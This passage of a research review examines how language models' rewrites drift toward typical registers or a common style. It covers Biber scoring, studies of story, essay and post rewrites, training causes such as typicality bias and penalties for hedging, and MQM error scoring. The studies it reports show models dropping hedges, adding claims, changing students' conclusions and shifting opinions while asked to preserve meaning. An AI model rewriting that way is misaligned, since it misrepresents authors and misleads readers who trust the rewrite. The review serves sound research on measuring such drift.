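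To score a text, an analyst turns each count into a rate, such as occurrences per 1,000 words, and standardises it:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

The average and the standard deviation come from a large reference collection. The standard deviation measures how much texts usually differ, so a z of 2 means that the rate is unusually high. The score on dimension k is then

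D_k = Σ z⁺ − Σ z⁻

where z⁺ stands for the features at the positive end of the dimension and z⁻ for those at the negative end.

The constructed example below shows scores for an engineer's email and a safety notice based on it. The scores use invented rates per 1,000 words for only three features of the first dimension.

| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Email | z | Notice | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
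| Contractions (positive) | 15 (10) | 35 | +2 | 5 | −1 |
| First-person pronouns (positive) | 30 (20) | 50 | +1 | 20 | −0.5 |
| Nouns (negative) | 180 (40) | 140 | −1 | 220 | +1 |

The email scores 2 + 1 − (−1) = 4, and the notice scores −1 − 0.5 − 1 = −2.5, so the rewrite moved the text 6.5 points toward the informational end. The model has matched the register if notices written by people average −2.5, but has overshot it if they average −1.

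Real scores vary more widely because they include more features. In Arnold's examples, a web post about whether skipping university is a barrier in life scores +41, while an announcement of a university lecture series scores −19.

A dimension score can fail to show a change in how certain a claim is. The modal verbs "may" and "will" both count toward Biber's persuasion dimension, so changing "may leak" to "will leak" could leave that score almost the same. Changing "don't" to "do not" throughout a text would lower its involvement score without changing the facts it conveys.

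Arnold's own experiment is useful mainly as an illustration of the method. He applied it to two models' rewrites of 9,691 web documents from a collection covering 47 registers. One model was based on GPT-2 and the other on RoBERTa, both from 2019, and a privacy mechanism deliberately added noise to their word choices. Both models moved the texts toward the informational end. With less noise, the RoBERTa rewrites came closer to the original style, but the GPT-2 rewrites stopped improving. Arnold suspects that GPT-2 had picked up a narrow style from the paraphrases in its training data.

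Newer models also have trouble matching human registers when they write from scratch. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, had seven open models produce conversations, news, stories, how-to articles and introductions to research papers. Every model differed from human writers in Biber's features, and which one came closest depended on the register, not on the model's size. The study measured only the distance from human texts, so we can't tell from it whether the models all differed in the same direction. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), ChatGPT's texts differed less between registers than human texts did, which is stronger support for a common style.

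### Personal stories in three models' hands

Van Nuenen's experiment with 300 personal stories tests rewriting more directly. The stories averaged 244 words and included transcribed oral histories, written recollections and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three prompts: improve it while preserving its meaning, just rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

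The table shows how much nine of the 13 style markers changed on average under the first prompt. All three models changed each marker in the same direction.

| Marker | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326 |
| Commas | +67 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53 |
| Emotion words | +14 |
| Word length | +9 |
| Sentence length | +7 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8 |
| First-person pronouns | −9 |
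| Contractions | −31 |

The increase in dashes looks extreme partly because the original stories contained so few. Even so, the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

To compare the prompts, van Nuenen divided each average change by a standard deviation to get Cohen's d. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. The average size was 1.11 for "improve", 1.16 for "rewrite" and 0.76 for the prompt about voice. Asking for the author's voice made the effect only 32% smaller than it was for "improve". GPT-5.4 and Claude also seemed to overcorrect, since they slightly increased contractions and shortened sentences.

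Claude's rewrites became more alike when it was asked to preserve the writer's voice. Their spread across a larger set of style measures was 16% narrower than that of the originals, compared with 9% narrower under the plain "improve" prompt. In one case, a writer said they "genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy", and Claude changed this to a "deep, almost instinctive need". It had apparently taken "voice" to mean something more literary than the writer's own phrasing.

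Changes like this can alter what a speaker commits to. In another story, a chief actuary told people to "try to go toward" a field that would give them a broad perspective. Gemini rewrote this as "I always advise seeking out roles that offer a broad perspective", which adds a claim about the actuary's habits. None of Van Nuenen's 13 markers measures such changes, so the experiment doesn't show how often they happen. The markers don't count hedges either.

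A common style would be easier to recognise if texts moved toward it from opposite directions. Van Nuenen reports one example, in which contractions fell in the oral histories but rose slightly in the written recollections, which were already fairly formal. A model that only made texts more formal would not be expected to add contractions to the recollections.

However, the evidence for the rise is weak. It comes from a breakdown for GPT-5.4 alone, in which contractions also rose in the Reddit posts, even though these already had the most. The effect size in the main text shows a slight fall for the recollections. Each of the other 12 markers moved in the same direction in all three kinds of story. The three kinds may all have started on the same side of the common style, but the experiment can't show whether a very formal text would move in the opposite direction.

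The rewrites lost much of what made each story distinctive. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source using only features of style. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would have been right 0.3% of the time.

Some of these changes might be ordinary editing, because a human editor would also add missing commas and tidy transcribed speech. Van Nuenen had no human revisions to compare with the models' versions.

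### Student essays revised by people and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues compared students' revisions with language models' revisions of the same drafts. The drafts were 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 as opinion pieces for a local newspaper. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and prompted them for a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, a completed essay or an expanded one.

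To compare the revisions, the researchers converted every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area with no human essays. The shift was largest when a model completed or expanded an essay, but it also appeared when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. Wording affects embeddings too, so these distances don't measure how much the meaning changed.

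When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the count of any part of speech by less than 5%. Asking for minimal edits made little difference, as the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and added 40% to 87% more adjectives.

Newspaper conventions don't explain this well. The students revised for the same newspaper as the models but changed far less. Published opinion pieces also often use "I" and personal anecdotes, which the models tended to remove, so the conventions don't explain those edits even if models can reproduce them better than students can.

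The models also used more emotional words. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while words for most emotions rose by less than 5% in the students' revisions. The models' vocabulary also became more analytical. A move toward a formal register does not easily explain this combination, because we would expect formal writing to be less emotional.

Part of the increase may come from denser prose. If half the words in a text are function words and a model cuts their share by 8%, the share of all other words, including emotion words, rises by about 8%. The counts also don't account for context, so a calm sentence about preventing crashes might count as negative. This may explain why readers in Röttger and colleagues' study found AI-assisted paragraphs less angry, even though models seem to add negative words.

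In some essays, the models also changed the conclusion. One student listed four arguments against self-driving cars before deciding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini reduced the four arguments to a remark that the technology is imperfect, and called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", which the student hadn't said. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions even under the minimal and grammar-only prompts, but they give examples rather than a rate.

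The expert's comments may explain some of the changes in content, but they can't be the main cause of the increase in emotional language, because the increase was even larger when the models didn't receive the comments.

In a separate experiment, 100 people in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 55 of them and let them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, and the others relied heavily on the model. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without AI.

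The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so we can't tell how much of these differences it caused. People without a strong opinion may be more willing to let a chatbot write their essay. The two experiments also don't clearly show a shift toward one common opinion, since the essays about money became more neutral while the edited examples about cars became more favourable.

### Why less variation fits both explanations

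Rewriting also makes texts more alike in complexity. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the collection and the model. All three models are old, but van Nuenen found a similar narrowing in much newer ones.

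The rewrites also contained fewer clues about their authors' personal characteristics. Software that predicts these characteristics was on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewrites, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some clues remained, including the link between negative words and neuroticism.

Sourati and colleagues looked for the same trend in published writing. Variation declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release. But it had already been falling in the abstracts, and in local news the amount of AI use did not reliably predict later changes in variation.

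These results fit the register hypothesis and the common-style hypothesis equally well. If a model made every abstract more like a typical abstract and every Reddit story more like a typical Reddit story, variation would fall within each collection, but abstracts and stories would remain as different as before. A shift toward one common style would also shrink the difference between the two groups. Measuring variation within each collection can't distinguish between these possibilities.

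### Posts whose opinions shift

Models can also change the opinion in a text without changing its register. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to improve social media posts on topics such as feminism, abortion and climate change while preserving each post's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the original and the rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

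The rewrites shifted in a consistent direction on most topics, which random misreading would not produce. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The main analysis leaves out posts that switched sides completely, because a user would be unlikely to publish them, but including them gave similar results.

One explanation is that the models' own opinions influence the rewrites. The researchers asked each model for a statement on every topic and found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between the opinion it expressed and the direction it moved people's posts. Atheism was an exception, since the models' statements favored it but their rewrites moved posts against it. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link of this kind for scientific findings, but a model's opinion on feminism may affect its writing differently from its belief in a research result.

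A common style might also contribute. If models prefer upbeat wording, an improved post may sound more supportive of its topic, and a classifier could score the change in tone as a change of opinion. This would explain the shift toward "in favour" on so many topics, though not the shift against atheism. A change of register is a poor explanation because both the source and the rewrite were social media posts.

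### When the requested style makes a difference

The clearest evidence that the request matters comes from style transfer, where researchers can vary the target style. In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a small model that rewrites short texts in a particular author's style, based on a few samples of that author's writing. They describe two kinds of failure. When the source was long and the target author wrote short, casual reactions, the model kept the main opinion but left out supporting details. When the source was short and the target author wrote more elaborately, it added content.

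In one short source, the writer expressed no respect at all for early-season sports rankings. When the model rewrote it in an elaborate style, it changed this to "not a big fan" and added that the writer was glad someone was enjoying the game and thought AJ Green was a good player. The source mentioned neither the game nor the player. The rewrite was longer than the source but less forceful.

In another example, the source reported that "approx 35 people" had attended a party and that there was more than enough beer. Rewrites in two different styles both dropped "approx", but their additions differed with the target style. One added exclamation marks to match its target author, and the other added that it had been a good night.

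These are selected examples from a small model that imitates individual authors, so they cannot be used to estimate how often larger models fail in this way. They do show that rewriting text in an elaborate style can add new claims. The conventions of safety notices might similarly lead a model to add a danger that the source never mentioned.

Large general models may be better at leaving the original style than at reaching the new one. Shin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on Reddit posts. On average, its rewrites moved away from the source author's style by 92% of the distance between the source and target authors, on a measure capped at 100%. But they ended up only 12% closer to the target author. HyperStyler's rewrites ended up 15% closer, so the task is hard even for a system designed for it. Rewrites that moved toward a common style would produce this pattern, but so would rewrites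 that missed the target in many different directions.

The description of the target style also affects the meaning of the rewrite. Yang and Carpuat gave a small Llama model a source text and a sample of the desired style. In an existing method, the model describes the sample in its own words before rewriting the source. In their new method, the model describes the sample using Biber's register analysis, and in one version it also contrasts the sample with the source. The table shows results for making informal comments about entertainment and music more formal. An automatic measure scored meaning from 0 to 1.

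| Version | Classified as formal (%) | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 6 | 0.87 |
| Free description of the style | 55 | 0.28 |
| Register description | 35 | 0.58 |
| Register description with contrast | 89 | 0.55 |
| Human rewrite | 92 | 0.88 |

Every model version preserved less meaning than an unchanged copy of the source. Style-transfer researchers usually worry about this trade-off between changing style and preserving meaning, but it is not fixed. Adding the contrast made many more rewrites formal with almost no further loss of meaning, and people changed the register while preserving meaning about as well as an unchanged copy did. Models may therefore lose meaning because of how they rewrite, not because the new register requires it.

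The free descriptions often included words such as "sarcastic" and "humorous", which can lead a model to change the author's attitude. Register descriptions more often used "informal" or "conversational". In one example, the source said that the footballer Verratti was practically untouchable and that his club wouldn't sell him even for €100 million. The model added praise such as "legend" when given a free description, but with register descriptions it adopted a chatty tone and kept the main facts.

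Yang and Carpuat also suspected an overshoot when they simplified medical abstracts. The version with contrast sometimes described the target style as "informal" when it was only less technical than the source. On average, though, its rewrites had almost exactly the same reading level as plain-language summaries written by people. A model could match a register's reading level and still overshoot its tone, so one measure isn't enough to rule out an overshoot.

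### How far the two accounts conflict

A model can move a text toward the requested register and also move all its rewrites toward one common style. The two accounts conflict only in their strongest forms, in which the request explains either none of the change or all of it.

Suppose that on Biber's first dimension, safety notices written by people average −10 and their letters to friends average +30. A model's notices average −14 and its letters +10. The model distinguishes the two registers, since its letters are much more involved than its notices. But both are more informational than the human versions, and the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 24. Someone who studied only one register would conclude that the model overshoots if they chose notices, or that it doesn't go far enough if they chose letters.

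A common style can't explain why models made the same scientific findings sound more certain more often when rewriting them as news than when paraphrasing them, or why HyperStyler adds material for one author and cuts it for another. The register hypothesis has trouble explaining changes in experiments where nobody requested a new register. Researchers could explain these changes by saying that models treat "improve" as a request for the register of edited prose, but they would have to predict this in advance.

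Neither account explains why models moved posts about atheism toward "against" but posts on most other topics toward "in favour". The direction seems to depend on the topic, so a test of either account has to keep the topic the same.

Safety notices are a poor test of whether rewrites move toward the requested register or a common style, because both explanations predict more impersonal and informational language. Asking a model to rewrite a technical source as a chatty email to a friend is more useful. If the email is more personal than the source, the model is responding to the register, but a common style may still be limiting the change if the email is less personal than the ones people write.

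## Why would a model pull a text toward what is typical?

Researchers haven't established the cause, but most of the evidence points to how models are trained. A model probably learns the conventions of a register from the text it first trains on, and later training may exaggerate those conventions or add new habits. Shortening the text and the model's own beliefs seem to explain less. Most of the studies on training tested models on answering questions or writing stories, so they are only indirect evidence about rewriting.

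Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns which answers people or other models rated higher. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

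### Conventions learned in pretraining

A model gives every next word a probability that depends on all the text so far, including the prompt. If the source contains "may leak", that makes "may" more probable in the rewrite, while a request for a news story makes the usual phrases of news more probable. If the request has the stronger influence, the model may drop the hedge. If this explanation is right, the changes will follow the requested register, and a base model will show them before any fine-tuning.

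Halverson's similar "gravitational pull" hypothesis is that human translators overuse prominent words and structures because these come to mind most easily. Her later version adds two influences, prominent items in the source language and strong links between the two languages, which help to explain why translators sometimes stay close to the source. The comparison with models is loose, since a model needs no more effort to produce an improbable word than a probable one.

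A model can also use a common form more often than its training texts do. Suppose 60% of news stories about new research use "discovered" and 40% use "found evidence". A model that always chose the more probable phrase would write "discovered" every time. In 2021, Eva Vanmassenhove and two colleagues found that machine translation systems produced a less varied vocabulary and fewer different word forms than the human texts they had learned from, which fits this amplification. Amplification would also explain why distortion increased when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness from word choice.

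The best evidence that typical choices originate in pretraining is an experiment with metaphors. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five topics they tested later, which included time and nostalgia. The model still favoured one particular comparison for four of the five topics.

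The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. That metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers when it was the one the model already favoured, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common choice. Food metaphors had no effect. After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies patterns but doesn't introduce them.

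That conclusion is a little too strong, because the model did learn an implausible comparison after the researchers repeated it five to seven times. The frequency of a comparison in the pretraining text also didn't predict by itself which one the model would favour, so models can't simply be repeating whatever appeared there most often.

Translation is a clearer exception. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B tended to give natural wording a higher probability than literal wording. They traced over-literal translations partly to unnatural training examples, and translations became more natural when they polished the examples before training. Similarly, if the rewriting examples in a model's training data tend to drop hedges, the model could learn to drop them too, whatever it learned in pretraining.

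### A reward for typical text

People may also reward typical wording when they compare answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and attribute it to a general human preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u(y) is how good the answer really is, p(y) is the probability that the base model gives it for a particular prompt, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

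A common form of preference training maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The strength of the penalty is β. The best solution gives each answer a new probability q(y) that is proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting the biased reward adds the factor exp((α/β) log p(y)), which is the same as p(y) to the power α/β. The new probability is therefore proportional to

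p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than one. Suppose α equals β, so γ is 2. If a base model writes a confident version of a sentence 60% of the time and an equally good cautious version 40% of the time, squaring these shares gives 0.36 and 0.16. Rescaling them to sum to one raises the confident version's share to 0.36/0.52, or about 69%, and lowers the cautious version's to about 31%. If the base model had written the cautious version 20% of the time, that version's share would fall to about 6%.

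Typicality bias favours whichever version was more likely to begin with, whether confident or cautious. If the cautious version had started at 60%, it would have risen to 69%. In this account, pretraining determines the direction of the change and preference training exaggerates it, which could make a model overshoot a register. Raters who cared enough about accuracy could cancel the effect. In the 60/40 example, the two versions would become equally likely if the cautious one were really better by 0.81β.

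To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. These estimates can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they were fitted to the average log probability per word fragment, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clearer writing.

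Preference training might favour common answers even without this bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty for moving away from the base model leads models to give majority opinions too much weight.

### How base models and tuned models differ

The evidence does not fit neatly with the idea that post-training only strengthens the conventions of each register. If that were all it did, tuned models should sound like exaggerated versions of human writers in that register. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about the first 500 words of human texts from several genres and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then used 66 of Biber's features to compare the results with what the human writers had written next.

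The base versions of Llama 3 came closest to the human texts. The tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech. They used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o, for which no base version was available, used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate. That word is normal in fiction but stands out in an academic article, so the tuned models were not just exaggerating each genre's conventions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also found that a base model matched human texts best overall, and that the effect of instruction tuning depended on the genre.

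Fiction shows the loss of differences between registers more directly. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing website, and had four versions of OLMo 32B, from the base model to the final one, continue them. In the final model's continuations, the differences in style between the three collections were more than 90% smaller than in the human continuations. For the *New Yorker* stories, conflict and surprise also gave way to neutral emotion. Typicality bias alone would not obviously produce this result, since making each story more typical of its own collection should keep the collections distinct. Post-training seems to add a common style as well.

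Studies disagree about which stage matters most. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable stories were to a base model from a different family. Supervised fine-tuning made stories from one model family 9% less surprising and those from the other 25% less, and preference training did not reduce surprise any further. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after fine-tuning.

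Model size may affect how much each training stage narrows a model's output. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how far each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations in OLMo-2 models. In the 7B model, fine-tuning reduced the range by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%, but in the 13B model the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that the distance between two model families' answers fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human texts they should match, so narrowing is not inevitable.

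Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that post-training makes models favor predictable writing when they judge stories. When they asked models which of two stories was better, post-training raised the preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, though, they could not exclude an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. A strong preference for predictable writing could reinforce the problem when developers use models to rank answers.

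### Penalties for doubt

Preference training could also remove hedges directly. Many developers use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and answers with phrases such as "I think" scored −1.86. In the older GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models that had gone through preference training expressed certainty more often.

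The human choices used to train the reward model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Raters were slightly less likely to choose texts that expressed doubt, but they did not favour emphatic certainty over plain statements. Training on these choices would tend to reward a model for deleting "perhaps" but not for adding "definitely". Deleting "perhaps" may be enough to mislead readers, because people in a quiz relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

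Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models, including the one from the 2024 study, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, their accuracy at choosing that answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

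In these tests, the answer expresses the model's own doubt. In a rewrite, "may" expresses the original author's doubt, and a rater who compared the rewrite with the original might object if the model dropped it. Belem and colleagues mention post-training as a possible cause but note that the earlier studies did not examine rewriting. A general penalty for doubt would explain why models made claims more certain even in academic prose, but not why GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings more often than it strengthened them, or why GPT-6 Astra softened so many claims in research papers. Developers may have trained these newer models to be more cautious.

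### Shortening and belief

If shortening were the main cause, hedges and conditions would disappear mostly from rewrites shorter than their sources. Length did not fully account for the changes Belem and colleagues measured, but it could still contribute, especially in summaries.

Preference training may encourage shortening. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalised long answers to mathematics questions, sometimes enough to favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The older model did the opposite. If texts lose qualifiers when models shorten them, this could therefore be a side effect of what raters and developers reward.

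If belief were the cause, a model would strengthen claims it accepts and weaken claims it doubts, whatever the register. This explanation is more plausible for political posts, where Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate link between belief and the changes, than for science news, where Belem and colleagues found none.

Familiarity with a claim could affect how a model rewrites it, even where belief in the claim does not. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have seen similar scientific findings in pretraining and fall back on the usual wording, whereas a radiology report describes a patient who is not in their training data. This would fit the lower distortion they found in radiology. Researchers could test the idea by having models rewrite invented findings about substances that don't exist.

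### Separating the causes

Pretrained conventions, fine-tuning examples, typicality bias and penalties for doubt all remain possible causes, and several may act together. The most useful comparison would follow one model through its training and have it rewrite the same findings at each stage, both as paraphrases and as news.

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Conventions from pretraining | The base model's news versions are already more certain than its paraphrases |
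| Examples in supervised fine-tuning | The difference first appears, or grows sharply, at this stage |
| Typicality bias | Preference training exaggerates whatever wording the base model favoured, including hedges |
| Penalties for doubt | Preference training removes hedges in every register |

Radiology reports would help separate the last two causes. Where "cannot exclude" is the base model's most likely wording, typicality bias should make the phrase more common, while a penalty for expressing doubt should make it rarer.

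*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 versions of Olmo 3 that could be used to test the role of preference data. Six were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or preference training first. If the versions trained only on mathematics or code distorted certainty as much as the others, preference data could not be the main cause.

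The base model is the hardest to test because it needs sample rewrites to show it the task, and confident samples could make its rewrites confident too. To avoid this, researchers could skip the rewrite and give the model the source and the opening of a news story, then compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations that differ only in whether they include "may".

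## How can translation error categories score a rewrite?

To find out how often models change commitments, researchers need a consistent way to count the changes and rate their severity. Many translation companies do this for translation errors with an error typology, a fixed list of error types with rules for marking and weighting them. The most widely used typology, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has a category for almost every change in the pump notice. But an MQM score reflects only the number and severity of errors, so to detect drift, annotators also have to record whether each change made the text stronger or weaker.

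### How MQM classifies errors

MQM came out of an EU-funded research project and turned ten in 2024. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, MQM 2.0. Users can choose error types from the complete catalogue, MQM Full, or start from a smaller selection, MQM Core. Both have seven top-level dimensions, which the table describes using definitions from Smartling's *What is MQM*.

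| Dimension | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The translation doesn't match the content of the source |
| Terminology | A technical term is wrong or non-standard |
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling or punctuation is wrong |
| Style | The grammar is acceptable, but the style is unsuitable |
| Locale conventions | Dates, numbers or addresses have the wrong local format |
| Audience appropriateness | The content doesn't suit the intended readers |
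| Design and markup | The layout or formatting is wrong |

Changes in commitments belong mainly under accuracy. A 2018 draft from W3C's Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group defines accuracy errors as failures to reflect the source, "allowing for any differences authorized by specifications". The specifications are the translator's brief, so changes the brief permits are not accuracy errors.

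The main types of accuracy error also apply to rewrites within one language. These constructed examples use the pump notice, whose source text is "The pump seal may leak after 2,000 hours of use. Check it monthly."

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The content misrepresents the source | "after 200 hours of use" |
| Addition | The text contains something absent from the source | "may leak dangerously" |
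| Omission | Something in the source is missing | "The pump seal may leak." |
| Overtranslation | The text is more specific than the source | "Check it on the first Monday of each month." |
| Undertranslation | The text is less specific than the source | "Check it at regular intervals." |

MQM also has a register category, but it is narrower than register-driven drift. W3C's draft defines a register error as text that is more or less formal than it should be, such as a formal letter full of contractions. The draft lists register under style, although the register entry gives fluency as the parent category. Either way, a reader can usually spot the error without seeing the source. Transius, a legal translation centre at the University of Geneva, also groups register with problems of form "rather than semantic impact" in its error list.

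A rewrite whose meaning has drifted often still has the right register, and may sound exactly like a safety notice. Annotators, the people who mark the errors, should therefore record drift under accuracy. The W3C draft supports this because it forbids them from classifying a problem as fluency if they can detect it only by comparing the text with its source.

Smartling's version of the newer wording defines an accuracy error as a mismatch with the "propositional content" of the source. Linguists often use that term for what a sentence describes, not the speaker's attitude to it, so a strict annotator could argue that "may leak" and "will leak" have the same propositional content. W3C's *MQM Terminology* avoids this problem by referring to the "intended or assumed meaning" of the source. Anyone who uses MQM to measure drift should tell annotators that a change in certainty counts as an accuracy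 error.

### From errors to a score

Annotators give each error one of four severity levels.

| Level | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects use or understanding, for example through a significant change in meaning | 5 |
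| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

Users can change these points and can also give some types of error more weight than others. A law firm might count accuracy errors double, for instance. The total penalty is

P = Σ (number of errors × severity points × weight of the error type)

and the basic score is

Score = 1 − P/W

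where W is the number of words evaluated, usually counted in the source. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online tutorial, gives an example with ten minor errors of normal weight and two major errors of double weight. The penalty is 10 + (2 × 5 × 2) = 30 points. In a 1,000-word text, that would be a score of 0.97.

A score as high as 0.97 would often fail. Lommel and colleagues use a sample pass mark of 0.99, which allows ten penalty points per 1,000 words. They suggest that a buyer of legal translations might allow only five points, while a company translating technical help written by users might accept 28. According to *Preliminary Stage*, another part of the tutorial, no single set of rules suits every translation, and an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another.

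Because the basic scores bunch together near 1, MQM also has a calibrated score. The user decides how many points per 1,000 words are acceptable (A) and which score out of 100 should count as a pass (T). The calibrated score is then

100 − (1,000 × P/W) × (100 − T)/A

If the user accepts ten points and sets the pass mark at 90, the text that scored 0.97 gets 70 out of 100, which looks much more like a fail.

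Translation companies can also follow ISO 5060, an international standard published in February 2024. ISO's *Translation services* (2024) recommends that people evaluate human and machine translations with a similar system of error types and penalty points. Its error types match MQM's top-level dimensions, according to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*. Evaluators count only departures from the specifications, not wording they dislike, as Balbo explains in *ISO 5060:2024*. Companies can't be certified for following the standard because it only offers guidance. The standard also defines evaluation as a bilingual task, so it doesn't formally cover rewriting within one language. MQM fits rewriting better because W3C's terminology defines an error as breaking a rule of good writing or good translation.

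### How well annotators agree

In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google adapted MQM for research on machine translation. They argued that having expert translators mark individual errors made evaluations better. The main annual machine translation competition started using MQM that year. Researchers still use the group's simplified weights of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation.

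Even experts often mark different errors in the same translation. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared three independent sets of annotations of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. They then had four language models annotate the same texts. The table shows agreement as an F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators mark all the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. Two marks counted as the same if they overlapped by at least one character. In the rows below the first, they also had to have the same severity or type.

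| Errors compared | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.01–0.02 |

The zero for register concerns formality in translations, where register errors were fairly rare. The figures for additions and omissions are more relevant to drift, and they are also low. Two annotators reading the pump notice might well disagree about whether "dangerously" is an error, or what kind of error it is.

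Lommel and colleagues regard this disagreement as unavoidable, because language is ambiguous and readers interpret it differently. They say trained annotators agree better about large samples than about single sentences, and cite earlier work suggesting that a stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Researchers could reach that by pooling 17 notices of 200 words each. Pooling reduces random disagreement but not a bias that all the annotators share. For example, annotators who are used to dramatic safety notices might all miss an added "immediately", however large the sample.

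Reviewing annotations does improve them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed annotations made by themselves, a colleague or a model. When reviewing their own work, they deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked, but added 30% more for Chinese–English translations and 41% more for English–German ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding errors they had missed. On a stricter measure that compares the marked characters, agreement between separate pairs of annotators rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 when both sides had reviewed their annotations.

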